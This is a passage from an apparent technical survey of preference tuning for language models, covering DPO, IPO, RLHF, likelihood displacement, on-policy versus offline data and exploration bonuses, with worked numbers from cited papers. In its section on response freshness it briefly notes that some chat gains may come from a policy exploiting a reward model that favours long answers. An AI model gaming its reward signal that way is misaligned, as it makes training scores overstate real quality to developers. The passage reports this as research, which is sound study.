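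They argue that the policy's task is usually harder than the reward model's. A reward model only has to score a finished response, but the policy has to choose each token before the rest exists. After the first few words of a reply to the presenter, the policy's next-token probabilities already have to reflect how good the possible endings are.

The same difference matters when labels are limited. Shi and colleagues constructed a two-token task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. With n labelled pairs, DPO's error is at least on the order of d/n, while a reward model's can be as low as k log(d)/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these error rates are 1,000/n and 69/n, ignoring constants. But reaching the lower rate requires a training method designed to find a few important features, which ordinary reward-model training isn't. Shi and colleagues also trained ordinary reward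 models and DPO policies from the same starting model on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, and the reward models did better than the DPO policies as the data shrank.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, found a similar gap in a test where a fixed reward model supplied all the labels, so they knew the true preferences. They trained separate preference models and DPO policies on the same data, from the same starting checkpoints. The preference models estimated the true preference probabilities better than DPO's implicit rewards did and were also more accurate on newly generated responses. Zhang and colleagues think this explains part of iterative DPO's advantage over offline DPO.

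The remaining premise is that the comparisons cover the responses the model can give. Suppose people compare only A and B, and 73% prefer B. With β = 1, DPO's loss is lowest when the ratio of B's probability to A's rises from 0.6 in the reference model to 1.63. A policy with that ratio could give a third response, C, 20% of the time, as the reference model does, or 98% of the time. The loss is the same in both cases, even though the KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.1 nats in the first and 1.5 in the second. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that DPO limits how far the ratio between two responses' probabilities moves from its reference value, but not how far each probability moves. RLHF's reward model would also have to score C without any comparisons that include it, but RLHF's KL penalty applies to every response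 the policy gives, whether or not people have compared it.

### Likelihood displacement

Because the loss depends only on the margin, it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose β = 0.1, the chosen response's log-probability falls by 2, and the rejected one's falls by 10. The margin rises from 0 to 0.1 × (−2 + 10) = 0.8, and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.37, but the chosen response is exp(−2) ≈ 0.14 times as likely as before. The loss would be the same if the chosen response's log-probability had risen by 4 and the rejected one's had fallen by 4.

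*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this *likelihood displacement*, and defines it as occurring when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair. If the chosen response started at 60% and the rejected one at 30%, the changes above would leave them with 8% and almost nothing, while all other responses would go from a combined 10% to 92%.

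Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Some decline in probability is correct, such as B's slight fall at the RLHF optimum in the presenter's example. In RLHF, the reward model's scores help determine which responses gain probability, but DPO's loss has no term for responses outside the labelled pairs, so their probabilities depend on how the update generalises.

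To see where the probability went, Razin and colleagues tuned models on one prompt at a time, each asking whether the model agreed with a statement and calling for a one-word answer. They first trained each model to give the preferred word, then applied DPO, and averaged the results over ten prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the gain went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

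A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden vector, and has another vector for each token in its vocabulary. The better a token's vector aligns with the hidden vector, the more likely the model is to produce that token. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction cancels whatever the two words have in common.

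Suppose the vectors, with invented numbers, are (2, 1) for "No", (3, 0) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes", where the first number represents how negative the word is. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the one for "No" gives (−1, 1), which points towards less negative words. A step in that direction changes the score of "Never" by −3, "No" by −1 and "Yes" by +3. The margin between "No" and "Never" improves as intended, but "Yes" gains the most. In a real model, the update also changes the token vectors, which can offset some of this effect.

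For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It sums the hidden vectors along each response, takes the dot product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen response's sum. A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. When they trained on 512-pair groups with different scores, the higher-scoring groups always showed more displacement. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen responses became more likely. The number of edits separating the two texts didn't predict displacement.

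Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often, but the models refused less often because many of the training pairs contained similar responses. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model being tuned. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose between them. The models already refused most requests, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. DPO reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

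The problem occurred with responses that came from the models themselves, so fresh data doesn't prevent it. Repeated tuning may make it more likely, because as a model improves at a task, both responses in a pair are more often good, and they become more similar.

Razin and colleagues tested two ways to prevent the drop in refusals. One was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The other was to add a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response. Both worked, but filtering raised the refusal rate more.

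### Unanimous labels and IPO

DPO has a different problem with pairs that everyone labels the same way. In the earlier example, 12 opposing labels stopped the margin at 2. Without opposing labels, raising the margin always lowers the loss, so no finite margin is best. The pair's weight shrinks as the margin grows, but it never reaches zero. At a margin of 5, the weight is down to 0.7%, but with β = 0.1, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's has already grown by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹.

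Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that when every label for a pair favors the same response, the optimal policy never gives the rejected one, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty has no effect on such a pair. A pair can easily look unanimous by chance. If 80% of people prefer one response, three randomly chosen people will all agree 52% of the time, and a pair with only one label is always unanimous. In practice, the margin stays finite because similar pairs with opposite labels push it in opposite directions and developers stop training early.

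In theory, RLHF has the same weakness, because a reward model would need an infinite reward gap to fit a pair on which all the labels agree. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that real reward models don't fit the labels that closely, partly because developers regularise them. The rewards stay finite, so the KL penalty still works. DPO lacks this protection because it leaves out the reward model.

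Their alternative, *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), gives each pair a finite target. Let h be the margin divided by β, which is how much the log ratio of the chosen to the rejected response has grown since the start. IPO minimises

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

The loss rises again if h goes past the target, so further training pulls it back. With β = 0.1, the target is 5 nats, which makes the chosen response 148 times as likely relative to the rejected one as it was in the reference model. If people disagree, the best value of h is lower. The table shows how much each method would multiply the ratio with β = 0.1 if many people labelled a single pair:

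| People who prefer the better response | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 1 million | 20 |
| 99% | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 134 |
| 100% | No limit | 148 |

The same β can have a different strength in each method, so a developer could choose a smaller one for IPO. The important difference is how the results grow as agreement rises. Going from 99% to 100% agreement barely changes IPO's result but makes DPO's infinite.

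The difference comes from how each method defines reward. DPO uses the log-odds that people prefer a response, which have no upper limit. IPO uses the probability that people prefer a response, averaged over the responses it was compared with. This average win rate can't exceed 1 and doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model.

However, a response's win rate depends on which responses it is compared with. Suppose 55% of people prefer C to B, 55% prefer C to A, and 95% prefer B to A. If 80% of the sampled responses are A and the rest are split equally between B and C, the average win rate is 86% for B and 55% for C. IPO then raises B more than C, even though a majority prefers C to each of the others. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that for any fixed way of sampling responses, some set of preferences leads to such a reversal. They also prove that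 IPO always gets the order right if preferences follow Bradley-Terry and the reference model gives all responses equally often.

With other reference models, a finite target can be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO can reach zero loss on a pair while the rejected response is still more likely. With β = 0.1, this happens when the reference model makes the rejected response more than 148 times as likely as the chosen one. IPO also doesn't prevent likelihood displacement, because its loss depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO too.

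Another way to keep the margin finite is to replace all-or-nothing labels with probabilities. Zhang and colleagues first train a preference model, then use its estimates as "soft labels" for DPO. If the preference model estimates that 80% of people prefer the chosen response, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39 instead of infinity. Their method can also mix soft labels with the original ones, in case the preference model is wrong. The method beat the other offline methods they tested and performed about as well as iterative DPO with 42% less training time. But it requires developers to train a separate preference model, which DPO was designed to avoid.

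## Learning from the current model's responses or from old ones

Offline DPO differs from RLHF in two ways: it trains on old responses instead of sampling new ones, and it has no separate reward model. When RLHF does better, either difference could be the reason. Developers can make the two choices independently, which gives four combinations:

| | Old responses | Responses from the current policy |
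|---|---|---|
| No separate reward model | Offline DPO | Iterative or online DPO, with labels from people, an AI judge or the policy's own implicit reward |
| Separate reward model | DPO with soft labels from a preference model | RLHF, and iterative or online DPO with labels from a reward model |

Iterative and online DPO appear in both rows because the DPO loss works with labels from any source. In one common version, the policy generates several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst become a new preference pair. This version is closer to RLHF than to offline DPO.

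New responses don't necessarily come with new human judgments. In many experiments that compare these methods, a reward model trained on the old pairs labels the new responses. The policy then trains on new text without any new information about what people prefer, so it isn't obvious why this should help.

### Coverage

Part of the answer involves *coverage*, or how well the labelled responses include those the tuned policy might produce. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) measures it by dividing each response's probability under the policy by its probability under the model that generated the data, then taking the highest ratio. In the presenter's example, the reference model gives C 20% of the time, so a policy that always gives C has a ratio of 5. If the reference model gave C one time in a million, the ratio would be a million, and the data would almost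 certainly not include the response that the policy always gives.

*Global coverage* means that this ratio stays below some limit for every possible policy, so every response has to be reasonably common in the data. *Local coverage* requires this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while RLHF needs only local coverage.

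The proof uses an example with three responses, A, B and C. The reference model never gives C, and nobody has judged it, so it could be terrible. Suppose DPO's implicit rewards for A and B are both too low by the same small amount, δ. The gap between A and B is then correct, so DPO's loss is as low as it can be. But A and B each have only exp(−δ/β) times their optimal probability, and the rest goes to C. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 gives C about 10% of the probability, and an error of 0.1 gives it 63%.

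RLHF avoids this because its KL penalty applies to C and any other response the policy samples during training. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the KL divergence of RLHF's optimal policy from the reference model can't exceed 2R/β. Developers can keep the scores in this range by clipping them. The protection is still limited, because a policy can stay within 5 nats of the reference model while raising a response's probability from one in a billion to 27%.

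*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical overview, attributes the result to online methods' ability to explore good responses that the data lack. In the proof by Song and colleagues, however, the new samples matter because they allow the KL penalty to be applied to the responses the policy actually generates, and applying the penalty requires no new labels.

They tested this with hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which trains on the old pairs with DPO's loss and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled responses. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats. Its win rate was still below PPO's, so the missing penalty explains some of the gap between offline and online methods, but probably not all of it.

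Coverage can also improve during tuning if the new responses get new labels. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse DPO in rounds, with each round's responses coming from the latest policy. If each round has enough labels, the updated policy is closer to the optimum and its responses are more informative about it, so the error shrinks by a constant factor per round. With responses from the starting model only, halving the error takes four times as many labels in the worst case. Ignoring constants, the number of labels needed to reach an error of 0.01 scales as ln(100), or about 4.6, for the on-policy method and as 10,000 for the offline one. The proof assumes a simple kind of policy and labels that follow Bradley-Terry exactly, so real savings could be much smaller.

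### The 2024 tests of the online advantage

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already looked for the cause experimentally in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They used four datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, and an 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled every pair in place of people. The offline method trained policies on these pairs with the IPO loss. The online method used the same loss on responses from the current policy, labelled by a smaller preference model trained on the same pairs. The online policies reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, even though the researchers tried many training settings for the offline method and only one for the online method.

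They then tested five explanations. One was that online tuning covers more responses. To test this, they saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and used them as an offline dataset. Training on these pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run exactly, but in random order they were little better than the original offline data, except on the general chat dataset. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that responses can be slightly out of date.

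The experiment rules out a wider range of responses as the full explanation in this setting, but it doesn't refute the theorem by Song and colleagues. The saved pairs cover only the responses that the online policy gave during training, and a policy that trains on them in a different order can drift towards responses they don't cover.

Low-quality data didn't explain the gap either. Tang and colleagues trained a model offline on pairs of much better responses, written by the final online policy, but it was only slightly better than the SFT model. Accuracy at judging pairs didn't explain the gap, since online policies wrote better responses even though they ranked less than half of the original pairs correctly, compared with 60% to 70% for offline policies.

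The last two possible causes of the gap were the loss and the size of the model. The researchers replaced IPO with a loss that only imitates the better response in each pair, and they tried policies with up to 11 billion parameters, compared with 770 million in the main experiments. The gap mostly remained in both cases. But tuning on the shuffled data matched online tuning when both used the imitation loss, and with larger policies it came closer to online tuning on two of three datasets. So coverage may explain more of the gap for today's much larger models than it did in the main experiments.

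Offline tuning did work better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model, the model at the start of training, than when the responses came from two later policies. Developers who use offline DPO therefore have good reason to collect new pairs from the model they are about to tune, even if an older or borrowed dataset has better responses.

### Why fitting a reward model first can help

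A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the labels it learned from. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that offline and online tuning have the same optimum if the policy and the reward model can express the same rewards and training is perfect. When they tried to recreate these conditions in an experiment, online tuning still performed better.

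Offline and online DPO were compared on summarisation with identical settings. The reward model and the policy started from the same SFT model and were trained on the same preference pairs. In the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries for each prompt, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new pair. GPT-4o, used as the judge, rated the online version's summaries better. A round of online DPO also improved a policy that had already been trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels.

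The two versions had the same regularisation and the same number of training steps, so neither can explain the difference. Swamy and colleagues also considered whether extra samples make the optimum easier to find, even if they add no information. When they nearly tripled the number of prompts in the online version, the win rate barely changed.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. They present it as unproven, but as the explanation with the least evidence against it. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and online tuning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rules. Offline DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the labels for complicated and accidental reasons. In support of this explanation, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summary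 from a batch almost as well as one the same size as the policy. This fits the theory by Shi and colleagues that scoring a finished response is easier than choosing each token.

Zhang and colleagues found more direct evidence that policies fit accidental patterns. They assigned the labels in a training set at random, so there was no real pattern to learn. They then trained a DPO policy and a separate preference model on this set, both starting from the same 1.4-billion-parameter model. The DPO policy memorised the random labels almost perfectly, while the preference model's accuracy stayed at chance. Real labels contain a lot of disagreement and error, so a model that can't memorise them has an advantage.

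### How fresh the responses need to be

To isolate the effect of fresh responses, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, kept the source of the labels the same and varied how often they updated the model that generates the responses. Offline DPO used only the starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Online DPO switched to the latest version of the model being trained after every training step, and "semi-online" DPO did so every 5, 10 or 100 steps. In every variant, an existing reward model ranked the chat responses and a program checked the mathematics answers.

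The table gives the scores on two chat benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the judge, and the percentage of correct answers on the mathematics test Math500:

| Method | Steps between updates | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | | 32.0 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | No updates | 39.4 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | | | 58.9 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 61.1 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
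| Semi-online DPO | 5 | 58.5 | 49.8 | |
| Online DPO | 1 | 62.8 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 1 | 59.1 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

Offline DPO achieved between about a quarter and just over half of online DPO's improvement. All the versions in each column got their labels from the same source, so fresh responses clearly helped by themselves. Some of the gain in chat could come from exploiting the reward model, which favoured long answers, although AlpacaEval adjusts for length. Exploiting the reward model can't explain the gain in mathematics, where a program checked the answers.

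Semi-online DPO, which trains on responses from a slightly older copy of the model, did about as well as online DPO in mathematics, even when the copy was updated only every 100 steps. It also came close on most chat measures. Updating the copy less often makes training more efficient, because it can generate many responses in parallel while the current model trains. In chat, though, waiting 100 steps made training too unstable to use. Lanchantin and colleagues used only 1,000 chat prompts, so the model went through all of them about three times between updates.

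The choice between online DPO and GRPO mattered much less than the choice between old and new responses. A later section covers Meta's comparison of the two methods on deployed chatbots.

### Whether on-policy tuning needs a separate reward model

Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that fills all four cells of the table at the start of this section's comparison of methods. They tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on a dialogue dataset, with a larger fixed reward model as the source of the true preferences. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds. In each round, the policy wrote eight responses to a third of the prompts, and either a separate preference model or the policy's own implicit reward chose the best and worst. The scores are average win rates against the SFT model's responses and the preferred responses in the dataset:

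| | Old responses | New responses each round |
|---|---|---|
| No separate preference model | 63.3% | 66.8% |
| Separate preference model with soft labels | 68.0% | 74.3% |

New responses alone added 3.5 percentage points, a separate preference model with soft labels added 4.7, and the combination added 11. Most of the gain in the bottom right cell didn't depend on soft labels, because ordinary labels from the same preference model gave 72.7%. In this simulation, the separate model still helped after the data became on-policy, and it added more than new responses alone did.

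Other results support this. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports that online tuning without a reward model beat offline RLHF but was not competitive with online RLHF that used one. Swamy and colleagues found that ordinary reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards and were better at picking the best of many new summaries.

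But a separate reward model isn't necessary if something else can judge the new responses well. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments, online DPO worked without one because a program could check the answers. Swamy and colleagues also ran offline DPO on a dataset in which the SFT model wrote all the responses and GPT-4o labelled them directly. This did about as well as a first round of online DPO, in which the reward model labelled responses from the same SFT model. The reward model became useful in the next round, when it labelled the DPO-tuned policy's responses, which GPT-4o hadn't judged.

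A reward model is therefore mainly a way to get more out of a limited number of labels. It matters less when a reliable judge can label every new pair. For open-ended chat, human labels are too expensive for that, so developers who want human preferences to guide online tuning will usually need a reward model.

### When offline DPO is enough

Offline DPO takes much less computing time. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, it took 0.92 hours, compared with 2.67 hours for three rounds of iterative DPO with a separate preference model. Stopping iterative DPO early gave worse results than offline DPO, with scores of 41.2% after one round and 61.8% after two, compared with 63.3% for offline DPO. Developers can also reuse the same pairs to compare many settings. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) likewise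 describes online methods as using extra computation to get better coverage, and concludes that both approaches are important.

Fixed data also prevent errors from compounding over rounds of training. When Zhang and colleagues reversed 45% of the preference labels, offline DPO's win rate fell to 37.6%. Iterative DPO's was 19.3% after the first round, 12.8% after the second and 11.3% after the third, because an unreliable preference model kept choosing the wrong responses. With 30% reversed, iterative DPO still finished ahead, at 54.4% to 49.1%. Chen and colleagues show theoretically that strongly on-policy data combined with large updates can also make a policy oscillate or collapse onto a few responses, through a feedback loop that a single run on fixed data doesn't have.

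Another advantage is that developers can read the pairs before training, remove those that would teach the wrong thing, and repeat the run to see whether a problem disappears. They can also filter out pairs likely to cause likelihood displacement, as Razin and colleagues did. In online tuning, the policy generates its training data during the run, so people can check only a small part of it before it affects the model.

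These strengths make offline DPO well suited to small fixes. Suppose a chatbot starts half its replies by complimenting the user's question, and the developers want it to stop. They can sample several replies to each prompt and pair one without a compliment with one that has one. The model already gives both kinds of reply often, so the data cover the behaviour the developers want, and the policy doesn't have to move far. Deleting the compliment from a reply would be a riskier way to make pairs, because the two versions would be nearly identical, and training on very similar responses can cause likelihood displacement.

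Offline DPO is less suitable when the starting model rarely gives good responses or the policy has to change a lot. After a run, developers can measure how far the policy has moved without collecting labels, by sampling its responses and using them to estimate its KL divergence from the reference model. If the divergence is much larger than the fix should require, the policy is probably giving responses that the old pairs don't cover, and the developers need to label some of the new responses.

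## Choosing which responses to compare

When developers collect new labels, they usually ask people to compare two samples from the current policy. Labels are expensive and many pairs improve the model very little, so researchers have looked for better ways to choose which responses to compare.

### Duelling bandits and regret

In a *bandit* problem, an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and observes the result only for what it chose. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) treats preference tuning as a *contextual duelling bandit*. In each round, the algorithm receives a prompt (the context) and picks two responses to it, and a person chooses between them. The algorithm observes only which response the person chose, not a score for either.

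Suppose the first labels for the presenter's prompt favour B over A, and nobody has judged C. Showing B again exploits what is known, but only a comparison that includes C can show whether C is better.

*Regret* measures the reward lost by not yet having the best policy. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, define it as the best policy's penalised reward minus the current policy's, added up over all rounds. In the presenter's example with β = 1, the optimum scores 1.03 and the untuned reference model scores 0.70, so each round with the reference model adds 0.33 to the regret. If the policy never improves, the regret after 1,000 rounds is 330. If regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, quadrupling the rounds doubles it, and the average regret per round falls towards zero.

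Total regret is the right measure when developers try out experimental answers on users, because users depend on the answers they get. Paid labelers don't, so developers can show them bad answers whenever that is informative, and can judge an algorithm by how good its final policy is and how many labels it took. Some of the theorems below limit total regret. Others limit only the final policy's shortfall, so an algorithm with that guarantee could still give users many bad answers during training.

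### The limits of passive exploration

*Passive exploration* samples both responses from the policy and relies on its randomness to produce something new. *Active exploration* uses the labels collected so far to choose more informative pairs.

Passive exploration works well when good responses are fairly common. The reference model produces C 20% of the time, so 36% of pairs include it. If C had a probability of 0.0001, there would be only an 18% chance of seeing it in 1,000 pairs (2,000 samples). A 95% chance would take about 30,000 samples for this one prompt. Real datasets often have a single pair per prompt, so developers rely on the model to generalize from other prompts.

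Missing a rare, high-reward response loses more penalised reward when β is small. Suppose one response has a probability of 0.0001 and a reward 1 higher than all the others. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives it only 0.03% of the time, so never finding it hardly matters. With β = 0.1, it does so 69% of the time, and missing the response lowers the penalised reward by 0.12. With β = 0.01, the loss is 0.91. A small β also magnifies errors in the estimated rewards, so a good response underrated in the early labels can become so rare that people may not see it again for a long time.

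In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove that, on a problem they construct with only two possible responses, online DPO has a fixed chance of staying at least 1/8 below the best penalised reward for ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 6 rounds with β = 0.05, 134,000 with β = 0.01 and 36 billion with β = 0.005. The same holds for offline and iterative DPO. Li and Yan cite 0.01 to 0.02 as the best values of β for InstructGPT, although the effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards. The proof uses a reference model that almost never gives the better response, so the result is a worst case and doesn't predict what happens in ordinary tuning.

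The same problem can arise outside the Bradley-Terry model, when preferences can form cycles and the goal is a policy that no other policy beats. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that a standard iterative method for this setting can need a number of samples exponential in 1/β.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that an algorithm can learn efficiently by sampling from the policy that looks best under the current estimates, without any extra incentive to explore. This doesn't contradict the worst case that Xie and colleagues found, because the paper's bounds contain exponential constants. Such a bound can start out too large to be useful even if it shrinks quickly as labels accumulate. The paper leaves open whether these constants are necessary.

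### Why lopsided comparisons teach little

Even when a good response appears, how much developers learn from a label depends on the other response in the comparison. Suppose developers want to know whether response B or C is better, and C's reward is 1 higher. If people compare the two directly, 73% choose C, and about 20 labels separate this from an even split by two standard errors.

If people instead compare B and C each with a bad response whose reward is 5 below B's, B wins 99.3% of the time and C wins 99.8%. Telling these two rates apart with the same confidence takes about 4,000 labels. If the bad response is 10 below B, it takes about 600,000. A response far better than both B and C causes the same problem, because both then lose almost every time.

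*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes a weakness in earlier theorems to this effect. Their proofs bound the error in the predicted choice probabilities, then convert it into an error in rewards by dividing by the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve. The slope is 0.25 when two rewards are equal, 0.007 when they differ by 5, and 0.00005 when they differ by 10. The resulting bounds therefore grow exponentially with R_max, the largest possible difference between two rewards. In the main theorem by Xie and colleagues, the number of labels that guarantees a given accuracy grows with exp(4R_max), so raising R_max by 1 multiplies that number by about 55. Large differences are common in practice. For example, when a question has one correct answer, almost everyone prefers it to a wrong one.

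### Optimistic bonuses

Many active methods use *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, which means they treat each uncertain response as if it were as good as the labels so far allow. If the response is that good, the policy has found an improvement. If it isn't, the new labels lower its estimated reward, and the algorithm tries other responses.

Xie and colleagues build this into online DPO by adding one term to the loss. Their method is called exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), and the term is

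α Σ log π(ỹ)

where the sum covers responses ỹ that the reference model gave in earlier rounds, and α sets the strength of the bonus. Since training minimises the loss, the term makes these familiar responses less likely unless the labels support them. Their lost probability has to go to other responses, which the policy then tries. In each round, people compare one response from the policy with one from the reference model.

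Xie and colleagues prove that the number of labels XPO needs depends on *coverability* and doesn't grow exponentially with 1/β. Coverability is the coverage that the best possible source of responses would provide, however poor the reference model's coverage is. In the two-response problem where online DPO fails, a source that gave each response half the time would cover both, so the coverability is at most 2. The theorem assumes that preferences follow Bradley-Terry, that the policy can represent the optimum, and that training finds the lowest point of the loss. Xie and colleagues expect that point to become harder to find as β shrinks.

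Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the theory behind several such bonuses doesn't produce optimism. In that theory, the reward model is trained with a bonus for raising the highest value that the RLHF objective can reach. With a KL penalty, the reward model can raise this value by adding the same number to every reward for a prompt. This doesn't favour any response over the others, so the policy is the same as it would be with no bonus. Under some other penalties, the bonus is harmful because it favours responses that the reference model already gives often.

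This objection applies to the theoretical formula, not to XPO as people run it. Li and colleagues show that the simplified terms in XPO and two similar methods satisfy their condition for optimism, which roughly requires the bonus to favor responses more strongly if earlier policies rarely gave them. Their General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) is a family of bonuses that includes these terms and also works with other penalties.

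### Choosing a better opponent

Another weakness of XPO is that it keeps comparing the policy's responses with the reference model's. As the policy improves, its responses win nearly every comparison, so the labels no longer show which of its good responses is best.

Sampling both responses from the current policy avoids this but can fail in a different way. Li and Yan give an example with three responses that the reference model gives equally often, one with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. VPO, an earlier optimistic method, measures uncertainty relative to a fixed baseline policy, which in this example usually gives the best response. The first pair has a 4 in 9 chance of leaving that response out. The other two then look promising because nobody has compared them with it, so VPO samples them again and compares them with each other, which doesn't reduce the uncertainty that made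 them look promising. If β = 0.1 and the rewards can range from 0 to 1, the policy has at least a 16% chance of staying 0.5 or more below the optimum for 11,000 rounds.

Li and Yan's solution is to compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, so the opponent improves along with the policy. They prove that total regret grows no faster than the number of rounds to the power (β+1)/(β+2), which is close to a square root when β is small. They also prove that the bound does not depend exponentially on any other quantity. The proof covers a fixed list of responses with no prompts, which is a much simpler problem than tuning a language model.

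A similar method, SE-POPO by Chen and colleagues, keeps the opponent fixed for a number of rounds, then replaces it with the policy trained during those rounds. Each replacement improves the opponent by at least a constant amount, so the number of replacements needed grows only in proportion to R_max. The bonus also differs, raising the policy's predicted win rate against the opponent instead of the policy's predicted reward.

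The resulting bound on the number of labels grows with the seventh power of R_max. If R_max doubles from 5 to 10, this bound grows 128-fold, while one that grows with exp(4R_max) increases by a factor of 485 million. The main proof assumes that choice probabilities are a linear function of known features, although an extension relaxes this. The guarantee applies to the final policy, so it suits paid labelling better than exploring on users.

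*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) bases the bonus on past comparisons. Its method, DEPO, represents each response as a list of numbers taken from the language model and each pair as the difference between two lists. Pairs get a larger bonus if they are unlike the pairs people have already judged. In the simplest case, the bonus for one kind of difference is proportional to 1/√(1 + n) after n comparisons, so 99 comparisons reduce it to a tenth of its starting size. In the theory behind DEPO, the bonus still contains a factor that grows exponentially with the scale of the rewards. The practical version replaces this factor with one estimated from the data.

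### How much the bonuses help in experiments

The theorems promise enormous savings in the worst case, but the measured gains are small. Three of the papers above tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds and tested it on AlpacaEval 2. Their training setups differed, so the scores are comparable only within a row:

| Experiment | Iterative DPO, no bonus | XPO | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
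| Xie and colleagues | 27.3 | 29.4 | |
| Chen and colleagues | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 (SE-POPO) |
| Li and colleagues | 25.7 | | 24.9 to 28.3 (three versions of GEB) |

Xie and colleagues warn that win rates on chat benchmarks can vary by 3 or 4 percentage points between training runs that differ only in random seed. Most of the gains in the table are smaller than that. In the SE-POPO experiments, the methods were even closer on new prompts when the judge was the same model that had labelled the training data, with win rates of 72.4% for DPO, 73.0% for XPO and 73.3% for SE-POPO. Both exploratory methods also produced slightly longer responses than DPO.

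One result from Chen and colleagues does support the argument about opponents. They ran iterative DPO with two ways of forming pairs. After three rounds, the policy's win rate against the starting model was 91.2% when both responses in a pair came from the latest policy, and 89.4% when one came from the starting model. With the second method, the rewards of the policy's responses hardly changed between the second and third rounds.

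Ordinary chat prompts may not need much exploration, because a fine-tuned model already gives good responses to most of them fairly often. To test a harder case, Li and colleagues removed about 5,000 problems from a mathematics set because the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve them within two attempts. They trained on the remaining 12,000, using a program to check the answers. Averaged over three test sets, the model solved 56.9% of problems at least once in 16 attempts with DPO, and between 61.9% and 62.8% with GEB. The gain was larger than in the chat experiments, as the theory would predict when good responses are rare.

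### Thompson sampling and disagreement

An algorithm can generate many responses, estimate how uncertain each one's reward is, and use the estimates to pick a pair, instead of adding a bonus to the loss. The usual way to estimate uncertainty is to train an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that start from different random values. Their predictions tend to agree where there are many labels and differ where there are few.

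Dwaracherla and colleagues tested two ways of picking the pair. *Double Thompson sampling* picks a random member of the ensemble and takes the response with that member's highest score, then repeats this with another random member. If both picks give the same response, the algorithm draws again. Each response is therefore picked roughly in proportion to the ensemble's estimate of the probability that it is the best. *Infomax* picks the pair for which the predicted probability that one response is chosen over the other varies most across members.

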